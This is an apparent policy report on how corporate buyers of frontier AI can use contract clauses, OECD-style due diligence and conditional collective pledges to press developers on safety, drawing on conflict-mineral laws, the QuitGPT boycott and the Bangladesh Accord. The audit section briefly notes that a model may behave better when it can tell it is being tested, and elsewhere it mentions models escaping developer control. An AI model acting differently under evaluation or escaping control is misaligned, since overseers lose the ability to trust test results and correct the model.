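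A customer's contract could supply the missing deadline, for example by requiring the developer to send a summary of the auditor's findings by June 30, 2027, and letting the customer end the contract if none arrives. The government still would not require the audit, but the developer would owe it to that customer. Developers would find this fairly hard to refuse in principle, since they have already publicly agreed to the audit, though they might object to sharing the results.

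A buyer shouldn't agree to a standard it can't read. In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for testing frontier models before release and intended to share it only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If a developer promises only to pass those tests, the customer can't tell how demanding the promise is.

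### Who has the power to ask

Most customers can't negotiate. They click to accept the standard terms, and Anthropic's terms require both sides to sign a special amendment. A firm spending $10 million a year can presumably speak to one of Anthropic's lawyers, but it still provides only a tiny part of the company's revenue. The five largest customers are in a far better position to insist on safety terms.

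Leverage also depends on the form of the contract. A customer that pays by consumption keeps its leverage because it can leave at any time, but it has little to offer in return for a safety promise because it hasn't committed to buying anything. A customer that agrees to a multi-year minimum can offer that valuable commitment in exchange for safety terms when it signs, but it has much less leverage afterwards.

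Anthropic wants such commitments. At the end of June 2026, its customers' remaining contractual obligations were about $10.8 billion, Kahn reports. The figure combines customers' advance payments with non-cancelable purchases that Anthropic has yet to count as revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). That equaled about 2.8 months of sales at the second quarter's rate. By the end of September the total had grown to $13.8 billion, but sales had grown faster, so it covered only about 2.4 months. Anthropic therefore still has reason to offer something in return for longer commitments.

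Suppose Anthropic offers a customer that spends $10 million a year a 15% discount in return for a three-year minimum. The customer could propose a 12% discount plus the safety clauses instead. It would pay $8.8 million a year rather than $8.5 million, so the clauses would cost it $900,000 over three years. If Anthropic refused, the customer would learn before signing that the company valued avoiding the promises at more than $900,000, or that its lawyers were afraid of setting a precedent.

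Without a right to leave, the same customer would lose most of its power once it signed. After one year it would still owe $17.6 million, whatever Anthropic did to its safety framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer's unpaid minimum fell due immediately when the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it for cause. A buyer with a minimum commitment should therefore have the contract treat a broken safety promise as cause. If the buyer can't get this term, one-year minimums are a reasonable compromise, since they earn some discount and force the developer to renegotiate every year.

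#### Has anyone won such terms?

The closest public example of a buyer requiring safety terms comes from the General Services Administration (GSA). Its June 2026 draft clause required notice within seven days of any change that weakened a model's safeguards, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). But the clause also barred models from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. Anthropic's Pentagon contract contained two terms that protected other people, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Anthropic wanted them and the Pentagon tried to remove them.

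It is unclear whether any private company has obtained a promise about a developer's safety framework, because companies rarely publish their contracts. Some large buyers do ask for unusual exit rights, such as the financial firms that wanted to be able to cancel during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but those firms seem to have been protecting themselves.

### Enforcing the promises

Suppose Anthropic promises a bank that it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and then skips a test. Courts and arbitrators normally compensate a customer for its own losses, and the bank would have none it could prove, because Claude would still summarise its loan documents as well as before. If the bank did lose money, the standard limit would cap the payment at a year's fees. The people endangered by the skipped test usually couldn't sue, because they aren't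 parties to the contract.

The parties could agree on a fixed payment for each breach. Cloud companies already give customers credits when a service goes down for too long, so a 5% credit for late notice of an incident would look familiar to both sides' lawyers. Courts in many countries would refuse to enforce a payment so high that it looks like a punishment.

A buyer might also ask a court to order the developer to keep its promise. Under Anthropic's terms, most disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, but either side can still seek such an order. Judges are reluctant to supervise complicated work over a long period, so a buyer is more likely to get an order requiring the developer to hand over an existing evaluation than one requiring it to run a research programme properly. This is a good reason to write clauses that require specific documents by specific dates.

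The right to leave avoids most of these problems, because the buyer doesn't have to prove that it lost anything. In the three-year example, leaving after one year would cost Anthropic $17.6 million in promised revenue. But if moving to another supplier would cost the buyer $3 million, it probably won't leave over a notice that arrived a week late, and Anthropic will know that. A smaller penalty may be more credible. If the contract let the buyer cut its remaining minimum by a quarter, each serious breach would put $4.4 million of Anthropic's revenue at risk, and the buyer could keep using Claude.

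#### Secrecy and resellers

Confidentiality weakens these clauses even when they work. OpenAI's 2025 agreement treated its audit reports as confidential and barred either side from speaking publicly about the relationship or the contract without the other's written permission. A customer that left because of a broken safety promise might not have been able to say so. Other customers would then not have learned about the broken promise, and the developer could have blamed the departure on price. The sample clause therefore lets the customer explain why it left, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or details of security weaknesses.

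A reseller can't promise that an AI developer will follow its safety framework, because it doesn't control the developer. But if a hospital buys a medical-records tool that runs on Claude, the toolmaker can promise to pass on any notice it gets from Anthropic. It can also agree to let the hospital out of the contract, or to switch the tool to another model, if Anthropic weakens its framework. These terms bind only the toolmaker, so Anthropic doesn't have to agree to them.

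The toolmaker would then lose money because of a decision by Anthropic, so it would have a reason to demand the same protection from Anthropic. Large buyers can speed this up. Letson and colleagues explain that the GSA draft made the main contractor either pass the terms along the supply chain or get written confirmation that the other companies had met them. A small hospital is unlikely to get that much from its suppliers.

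#### Paper compliance

Even an enforceable promise may change very little. A developer that has agreed to follow its framework can write a vaguer one, and an executive can sign the yearly statement of compliance without checking much. A clause that lets customers leave when a developer weakens its framework also gives developers a reason not to publish a strong one. For example, Anthropic would have been less exposed to such a clause in February 2026 if it had never promised to pause.

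A serious objection to tying a contract only to the developer's own framework is that the developer can gain by promising little. A buyer can reduce this problem by adding a few minimum requirements from other sources, such as the EU code's rules on independent evaluation. It can also ask for things that are hard to fake, such as the auditor's name and a report by a fixed date, and reward a developer for strengthening its framework, for example by agreeing to a longer minimum commitment.

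Buyers can also comply only on paper. A procurement department might file the developer's notices without reading them, then cite the notice clause when someone asks whether the buyer takes AI risk seriously. The contract should therefore name a person at the buyer to receive the notices, and the buyer should decide before signing which events would make it end the contract.

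## What do conflict-mineral and supply-chain laws show about buyer responsibility?

Some laws already make companies check their suppliers for serious harms and act on what they find, a practice known as responsible sourcing. The best-studied case concerns minerals from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups control or tax many of the mines. American buyers changed what they bought, and researchers still disagree about whether this helped people living there.

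### How the laws work

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, relies on disclosure. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the process. A company first checks whether its products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. If they do, it makes reasonable inquiries about where the minerals came from. If it has reason to suspect they came from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, it must investigate whether armed groups profited and publish a report. The company may keep buying the minerals whatever it finds, because Congress left it to investors and customers to react.

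The conflict-minerals rule is weaker than it was at first. An appeals court held that the rule violated free speech by forcing companies to say their products had not been found "conflict free". Since 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have said they won't recommend action against companies that skip the investigation. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* explains that companies must still comply with the rest of the rule. In March 2026, a committee sent the full House a bill to repeal conflict-mineral disclosure requirements (*119 HR 7085 RH*). In June, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements himself.

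The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds, began in 2003. Hassoun, in *Ethical Consumption*, traces it to the civil war in Sierra Leone, where diamonds paid for much of the fighting. Governments certify that each shipment is free of conflict diamonds, and members trade rough diamonds only with one another. But the scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebels against legitimate governments, so a diamond from a mine where government soldiers beat the miners can still get a certificate.

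France, Germany and the European Union require due diligence across many industries. France's 2017 law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm by their subsidiaries and established suppliers, and victims can sue if a poor plan leads to harm. In 2025 a Paris appeals court upheld an order requiring the postal group La Poste to improve its plan, which described the risks too generally.

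Germany's supply-chain law took effect in 2023 and now applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. These companies must examine their direct suppliers every year, but more distant suppliers only when they have concrete signs of abuse. Authorities can fine offenders and exclude them from public contracts. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report in *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (2025) that the German cabinet had proposed easing the reporting duties and penalising only serious violations.

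The EU adopted a similar directive in 2024 but narrowed it before it applied to anyone. Under a revision agreed in December 2025, it will cover only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales, starting in July 2029. The revision also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force in the United States since June 2022, puts the burden of proof on the importer. Customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labour, and they keep it out unless the importer has clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. A company that can't trace its materials may lose its shipment under this act, whereas under the Dodd-Frank rule it can report that it doesn't know where they came from.

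### Do any of these laws cover buying AI?

| Law | What it covers | Does it cover paying for access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, section 1502 | Four minerals in manufactured products | No |
| Kimberley Process | Rough diamonds | No |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Imported goods | No, though it can cover imported servers |
| German law | Goods and services | Yes, but mainly for listed abuses such as forced labour |
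| French law | Goods and services from established suppliers | Yes, and perhaps for catastrophic risk |
| EU directive | Goods and services | Yes from 2029, and perhaps for catastrophic risk |

A large German insurer that buys directly from OpenAI should include OpenAI in its yearly risk analysis, which might examine how OpenAI's contractors treat the people who label training data. But lawmakers wrote the German list of abuses with factories, farms and mines in mind, and it barely covers the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. If the insurer instead buys a product built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI becomes an indirect supplier and the insurer's duty is even weaker.

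The French law refers more broadly to people's health and safety, and the EU directive covers potential as well as actual harms and includes the right to life. A lawyer could argue that both require a buyer to consider whether its AI supplier might cause a disaster. The argument appears untested, and a court would probably want a closer link between the purchase and the danger than anyone can show today. For now, none of these laws clearly requires an AI customer to investigate catastrophic risk.

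### What happened in eastern Congo

Buyers reacted to Dodd-Frank long before the first reports it required were due in 2014. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, recount that Congo's government banned small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, probably in response to the act. In April 2011 a coalition of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals hadn't funded the conflict. Many American companies avoided the whole region, which was easier than finding out whether a particular mine funded the conflict.

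Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76%, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin. They attribute about a quarter of the fall to traders rerouting minerals through secretive jurisdictions. For every 100 tonnes the region used to export, about 24 still left by the usual routes, 18 went through those jurisdictions and 58 disappeared from the trade. No electronics company could have done this alone, but buyers together had the power to change the market, even though the law let them buy from anyone.

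The people who lost most were often miners and their families. Parker and colleagues studied villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the zone that buyers avoided. They compared infant deaths there with those near similar mines outside the zone and in villages inside the zone but farther from a mine. Deaths had followed similar trends in all these places before the act. Parker and colleagues estimate that the act raised deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in the villages near the avoided mines. Families there also used fewer health goods such as mosquito nets, which suggests that lost income was part of the cause. Deaths did not rise near gold mines, which had largely escaped the boycott.

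Parker and colleagues calculate that, for a drop in violence to offset the extra deaths, the act would have had to prevent 116 armed clashes near a village in an infant's first year. Only 0.4% of the infants lived near that many. The study covers children born before 2013, so it measures the effects of the sudden boycott and not of the reporting system that followed.

#### Did violence fall?

The first studies found that violence rose. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that looting of civilians increased and militia battles shifted towards gold-mining areas. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, used a larger set of mines and followed events through 2015. They found that in territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common, looting 51% more common and violence against civilians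 28% more common. Gold is easy to carry and hard to trace, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets that the American rule doesn't cover. Jeffrey Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* included Congo's neighbours and found no evidence that conflict fell across the region.

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024). They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas with other areas from 2010 to 2019, both in the countries the rule covers and elsewhere. After reporting began in 2014, conflict in the covered mining areas fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Within eastern Congo, they found less conflict where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and weak evidence of more conflict where gold mines were common.

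Much of the disagreement is about when the policy began. Suppose an area had 100 violent events a year before 2010, 160 a year during the boycott and 104 a year after 2014. Violence fell by 35% if you count from 2010, but it is slightly higher than before the law if you count from earlier.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of Baik and colleagues. The paper uses monthly data from 2004 to 2022 to compare the territories most exposed to the policy with less exposed ones. Violent events became 69% more likely in exposed territories with an average number of gold mines, but there was no significant effect for the other three minerals. GAO used much the same method and also found no reduction in violence. The two results aren't independent, because at least one of the paper's researchers also worked at GAO.

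Fairly strong evidence shows that the law didn't bring peace and made some gold-mining areas more dangerous. Whether it eventually calmed the other mining areas is still disputed. Experts told GAO they wouldn't have expected the rule alone to reduce violence much, since armed groups also tax roads, crops and households. The rule did produce information. According to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, companies identified 1,041 smelters and refiners in the first years of reporting, compared with about 180 publicly known before.

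### What carries over to AI

#### Inspecting a few companies

Nobody can tell which mine ore came from once a smelter has melted it, so auditors check where smelters get their ore. Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or through suppliers, once it was certified. Companies also moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their disclosures, which suggests they cared about their reputations.

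Frontier AI is much easier to inspect in this respect because it has a handful of developers, while the mineral supply chain has a thousand smelters and several thousand mines.

Deciding what an AI audit should look for is harder. A smelter's auditor checks past events, such as where a truckload of ore came from and who was paid for it. An AI auditor has to judge the chance of a disaster that may never happen, and no agreed standard says how small that chance must be for a model to pass. An AI certificate could reasonably confirm that a developer ran certain tests and reported incidents on time, but customers might take it to mean that the model was safe, much as a Kimberley certificate can reassure someone about a diamond from a mine with violent guards.

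It would also be hard to tell whether the inspections worked. Researchers can count battles in Congo, but after 16 years they still disagree about how conflict-mineral laws affected the fighting. If AI buyers demanded better safety practices and no catastrophe followed, nobody would know whether the demands had helped.

#### Leaving altogether

The House committee's leaders quote a Rwandan minister's complaint that Dodd-Frank created an "Africa-free" market instead of a conflict-free one. Rwanda has an interest in the matter because it has historically been the main exporter of smuggled Congolese tin, tantalum and tungsten, but the collapse in exports supports his complaint.

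Abrupt withdrawal is easier to defend for frontier AI than it was for Congo's tin, because no population as poor as Congo's miners depends on American companies buying Claude. In a boycott, buyers would lose a useful product, the developers' staff and shareholders would lose income, and some patients or small businesses might suffer too.

AI buyers have fewer alternative suppliers, however. A manufacturer could buy tin from another continent, where no militia taxed the mines. A company that needs a frontier model can choose among only a few developers, all of which are in the same race. It could switch to an open-weight model, but this could just move the problem, as happened when fighting shifted to gold mines. A law that required detailed reports from customers of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not from customers of less transparent developers, could shift spending to companies that buyers know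 even less about.

#### Costs for small suppliers

The prices miners received fell by about 16% in the countries Dodd-Frank covered, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin. Traders who could hide a mineral's origin bought it cheaply and kept part of the difference.

Reporting companies faced substantial costs at first. The SEC estimated $429,000 to $657,000 per company to set up a system, and $34,000 to $101,000 a year afterwards. The House committee's leaders cite a total of $709 million, or about $540,000 for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, so the two estimates roughly agree.

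An expense of $657,000 would take a third of the revenue of a software start-up with $2 million in annual sales. Anthropic earned that much about every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026. AI buyers should therefore ask the developer the difficult questions and ask a small toolmaker only which models it uses, how it buys them and what the developer has told it. If every customer sends the toolmaker its own 200-question form, it may give up and sell itself to a larger company.

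Certification can also protect established suppliers. Nagamori and Nishimura (2025) found in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* that almost all of Congo's tin went to Malaysia after 2012, because smelters there had the right certification. The pattern continued after regulators relaxed the Dodd-Frank rule in 2017 and ended only when Chinese manufacturers rushed to buy tin in 2019. Their estimates use very small samples, with only 47 monthly observations for the main period, but the trade figures clearly show the shift to Malaysia. An expensive AI certificate could similarly help the largest developers keep out smaller and possibly safer rivals.

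#### Audits that miss abuses

GAO estimates that 62% of the companies that investigated their minerals in 2023 couldn't determine where the minerals came from. Inspectors visited only about two-thirds of Congo's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tracing scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, carry tags from approved mines.

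Inspectors could visit every frontier developer and still miss a great deal. The developer usually decides which models and records they see, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. As with mines, reports from people on site can reveal what a scheduled audit misses. One tracing organisation in central Africa recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year and classed 159 as highly serious. An organisation that recorded none would be less believable. A buyer should be careful about favouring a developer just because it reports fewer incidents, since it may be looking less hard for them.

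### Due diligence for one AI purchase

Many companies use minerals guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to comply with Dodd-Frank. Its five steps are to set up a system, identify risks, respond to them, get an independent audit, and report. AI customers can adapt these steps without waiting for a law. For example, an insurer could follow them before spending $2 million a year on claims software that runs on a frontier model.

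1. **Find out who gets the money.** The insurer puts one manager in charge, with the power to stop the purchase. She asks the toolmaker which developer's model it uses, which cloud provider supplies it and roughly how much of the price reaches the developer. If the answer is 40%, the insurer will be sending that developer $800,000 a year.
2. **Look for serious risks.** She reads the developer's safety framework, its test results for the current model and its incident reports. Published safety ratings may help to rule out a bad supplier. She lists bad results separately from missing ones, because a developer that publishes no biological-weapons test may have run one and passed.
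3. **Respond to the findings.** Her staff try a non-frontier model on a sample of old claims and choose it if it works well enough. If it doesn't, she sends the developer questions about the gaps and asks the toolmaker for suitable contract terms. Before the answers arrive, she writes down which ones would make the insurer sign a shorter contract or none.
4. **Use an independent check.** The insurer can't audit a frontier developer itself, but it can read an outside evaluation and note what the evaluators weren't allowed to see. If no such evaluation exists, that goes on the list from step 2.
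5. **Publish the result and repeat.** Once a year the insurer reports what it spent, what it asked for and what it received. It goes through the steps again before renewing, or sooner if the developer has a serious incident.

Two employees could probably do this in three weeks. At $100 an hour, it would cost $24,000, or 1.2% of the first year's price. A five-person firm with a $5,000 subscription can't spend that much, but it could do the first two steps in an afternoon.

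Suppose the manager finds good tests for misuse but no outside evaluation of whether the developer could lose control of its models. She could recommend a one-year contract instead of a three-year one and tell the developer what the insurer will need to see before it renews. If there is still no outside evaluation after a year, the insurer can decline to renew. By then the developer will have had a chance to improve, and the insurer will have had time to find another way to handle claims.

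## Can buyers act together?

A firm that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic provides about 0.03% of its revenue, so Anthropic would lose little by ignoring the firm's demands. The 11,900 or so customers that each spend at least $100,000 together provide about three-quarters of its revenue, and Anthropic couldn't ignore them if they all demanded the same thing. Acting together therefore addresses much of the worry that one buyer changes nothing. But each buyer still has a reason to wait, because the first firm to give up Claude loses a useful tool and others may not follow.

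### A pledge that waits for others

Under a conditional pledge, each buyer promises to act only if enough others make the same promise, so none has to fear acting alone. In the earlier example of two insurers, each could promise to refuse AI only as long as the other did, so neither would risk being undercut. The pledge would need a penalty for breaking it, though, because either firm could still gain by doing so.

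The organisers have to decide how much support the agreement needs before it takes effect. Counting signatures would give a five-person firm the same weight as a global bank, so it makes more sense to count the signatories' share of the developer's revenue. Some American states have a similar agreement for presidential elections. Each will give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined hold a majority of all electoral votes.

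Suppose a pledge takes effect when its signatories provide 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Each signatory would then halve its spending until Anthropic agrees to let outside evaluators test its models and to warn customers before it weakens its safety framework. Anthropic took in $35.3 billion in the year to September 2026, so the threshold is $3.53 billion. The five largest customers spent at least $1.6 billion on average, so three of them could probably reach it. Without those five, it would take about 2,300 of the other large customers, whose spending averaged about $1.5 million.

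| Signatories so far | Combined spending | Share of revenue | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 firms spending $10 million each | $0.20 billion | 0.6% | Nothing |
| Plus one of the five largest | $1.80 billion | 5.1% | Nothing |
| Plus another of the five largest | $3.40 billion | 9.6% | Nothing |
| Plus 15 more firms spending $10 million each | $3.55 billion | 10.1% | Halve their spending unless Anthropic agrees |

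Anthropic would then stand to lose about $1.8 billion a year. Meeting the two demands would cost it far less, so it would probably negotiate, and the signatories might never have to cut anything. This makes signing much cheaper than acting alone. Suppose a firm would lose $1 million a year by halving its use of Claude. If there is a 30% chance that the pledge takes effect, and then a 20% chance that Anthropic refuses, signing has an expected cost of $60,000 a year.

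A low threshold is easier to reach but gives the signatories less power. A high one may never be reached, and firms could sign for the publicity, knowing they would never have to act. Companies rarely want competitors to know what they spend on AI, so an accounting firm could check each signatory's bills in private and publish only the total.

The example also depends heavily on a few companies. If some of Anthropic's largest customers are resellers, they can't halve their purchases without steering their own customers to another model or rationing their use.

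### QuitGPT

The best-known attempt to organise AI customers against a frontier developer was a consumer campaign, QuitGPT. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) dates the campaign to early February 2026, weeks before OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Its organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a fund supporting President Trump, and that the US immigration agency used a screening tool powered by ChatGPT. Brockman also contributed half of a $100 million fund that opposes state regulation of AI, according to Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT*.

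The campaign attracted far more attention after February 27, when OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks broke down. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. Organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants within days and more than 2.5 million about a week after the deal.

These numbers cover more than cancelled subscriptions. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* explains that the 1.5 million included people who had shared a boycott message or signed up on the campaign's website. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the 2.5 million combined people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or posted about the boycott. By June the claimed total had reached four million and also drew on app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people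 to delete ChatGPT*. Sharing a post is much easier than joining the campaign. Early on, GameRevolution's *Here's Why 'QuitGPT' Campaign is Trending* reported 1.5 million likes for one of the campaign's Instagram posts but only about 17,000 sign-ups on its website.

Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps, has better evidence of what people did. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on February 28 from the day before. From then until March 3, they averaged three times their level in the previous month. But Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and the app had only 2% fewer daily American users than a week earlier.

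Claude's gains were more visible. Its US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day, when it reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. But Claude had already climbed about 100 places in the App Store between late January and February 22, so the boycott can't explain most of its rise. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

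#### Did OpenAI lose money?

Any lasting effect on OpenAI's revenue is too small to see. ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June, 62% more than a year earlier (TechSpot (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*). In February OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). By December the combined total had grown by about 70%, to more than 100 million (Faisal (2026), *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

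This may be because too few people took part. About one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users had an individual subscription in February. If all 2.5 million participants used ChatGPT and were as likely as other users to subscribe, about 140,000 of them were subscribers. At $20 a month each, losing them all would have cost OpenAI $33 million a year, or 0.08% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Even if every participant had been a subscriber, the loss would have been 1.5% of revenue.

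OpenAI also loses many subscribers in an ordinary week. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes research using the card payments of 174 million American consumers. The four largest AI providers kept only 20–45% of their subscribers over a year, and switching increased around major model releases. If OpenAI kept 45% of its 50 million subscribers over a year, it would lose an average of more than 500,000 a week without any boycott.

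Some figures look better for the campaign. ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), but users were also choosing Google's Gemini, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute. Card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show that the number of consumers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and June, but that period began before the boycott.

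OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that partly blames the poor reception of a new model. A boycott that peaked in March is a much less likely cause.

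The campaign may have had more effect on the Pentagon contract. OpenAI added limits on surveillance on March 2, which TechSpot attributes to the consumer backlash. Civil liberties groups had also criticised the contract, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. If the boycott helped, it did so through bad publicity, because cancelled subscriptions could hardly have shown up in OpenAI's accounts after three days.

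QuitGPT also did little to slow the race. It recommended some small privacy-focused services, but also Claude and Gemini, whose developers are in the same race.

#### Narrow and easy targets

In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted the city's buses in 1955, not segregation as a whole. Drinkers who boycotted Bud Light in 2023 could order another beer. Campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed, he thinks, because they asked people to give up too much. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds, and he considered OpenAI vulnerable because it was losing money and market share.

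Sceptics reply that a few famous successes can't show that narrow boycotts usually work, since people forget the failures. Montgomery is also an awkward example, because walking to work for 381 days was hard and a court case ended segregation on the buses. OpenAI's vulnerability is doubtful too, because investors have been willing to cover its losses. A free user who leaves may even save the company computing costs, though it now loses some advertising income. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users.

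Bregman's advice about narrow targets still seems sensible for companies, which can ask one developer for one specific change. But leaving a developer is rarely easy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a customer may have to rebuild when it moves to an open-weight model, including coding tools, passwords and access rules. A pledge to sign no new long-term contracts would therefore be easier to keep than a pledge to leave within a month.

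### Buyers who set binding terms

Other groups of buyers have won enforceable promises. In 2012 the clothing company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed a factory safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect only once four companies had joined. Fewer than four had joined by April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed a stronger agreement, the Bangladesh Accord.

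The Fair Food Program grew out of a boycott of Taco Bell by Florida tomato pickers. Large food companies now buy tomatoes only from growers that follow a code of conduct, and pay a little extra, which the growers pass on to workers. Frontier, a fund unrelated to frontier AI, promises to buy carbon removal years in advance to give start-ups a reason to develop the technology.

| | Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Fair Food Program (2011) | Frontier (2022) |
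|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 clothing companies, with global and Bangladeshi unions | 14 large buyers, including McDonald's and Walmart, and most Florida tomato growers | Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey; others later |
| Enforceable terms | Brands must drop factories that refuse repairs; unions can take brands to arbitration | Buyers must stop buying from growers suspended for breaking the code | Purchase contracts; in the larger ones, buyers pay only for carbon removal delivered |
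| Measures | Hazards found and repaired in about 1,600 factories | Audits, workers' complaints and extra pay | Tonnes of carbon dioxide removed |

The Accord's unions began two arbitration cases against brands in 2016, and one brand settled for $2.3 million. Factories eventually repaired more than 90% of the hazards that inspectors had first found. Besides scheduled inspections, the Fair Food Program has a hotline that workers can call at any hour, and its auditors interview at least half the workers on a farm. AI developers' employees could similarly report skipped safety tests to an organisation that customers fund.

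All three groups can check whether a supplier has done what it promised. AI buyers could likewise enforce steps such as testing and reporting, though they wouldn't know how much each step reduces the risk.

Frontier's method would have another drawback for AI. If buyers promised $500 million of business to the first developer to meet a safety standard, they would also be giving it $500 million to spend on racing its competitors. They could avoid this by spending the money instead on independent safety evaluations that developers would agree to undergo.

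The Accord also shows the danger of a threshold that isn't reached in time, since most brands signed only after the collapse. If AI buyers wait for a comparable disaster before acting together, they could be much too late.

### Groups of AI buyers

Buyers of AI already cooperate, mostly to protect themselves and the people their systems affect directly. San José, California, organised the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of American public agencies have joined. The coalition publishes a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which suppliers describe how they trained a system and how well it works. These documents cover issues such as accuracy, bias and privacy, which a city needs to check before it uses software to sort housing applications.

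The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has written questions about bias to put to sellers of hiring software. It has also written standards for recording where data came from. The Coalition for Health AI, which includes hospitals and technology companies, has designed a label for describing medical AI products. Because sellers belong to the coalition, it is better placed to agree on labels than to organise a refusal to buy.

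None of these groups' best-known documents addresses catastrophic risk. They cover the product on sale, but not how its developer will build the next model. The GovAI Coalition could add two questions to its fact sheet about which company trained the underlying model and whether that company will tell customers when it weakens its safety framework. Hundreds of agencies could then ask the same questions without each hiring an expert.

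### Competition law

Companies that agree not to buy from a supplier may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some group boycotts as automatically illegal. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. In 1982 it had protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of Mississippi who were demanding equal rights.

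QuitGPT's consumers resemble the Mississippi residents because they were protesting politically and stood to gain little money. Ten banks that jointly halved their spending on Claude would be harder to defend, particularly if they also asked for lower prices. Good intentions might not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

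European rules leave somewhat more room. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines let competitors agree on sustainability standards under certain conditions, such as the standard being voluntary and open to everyone. It is unclear whether AI safety would count as sustainability. The guidelines also treat joint purchasing as unlikely to raise competition concerns when the buyers together have no more than 15% of the relevant markets.

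Buyers can reduce the legal risk by publishing the same questions and contract terms and then deciding separately what to do about the answers. But they would lose the main advantage of a conditional pledge, that each buyer knows the others will act. Before trying such a pledge, companies could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge the plan.

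### Free riding, differing aims and retaliation

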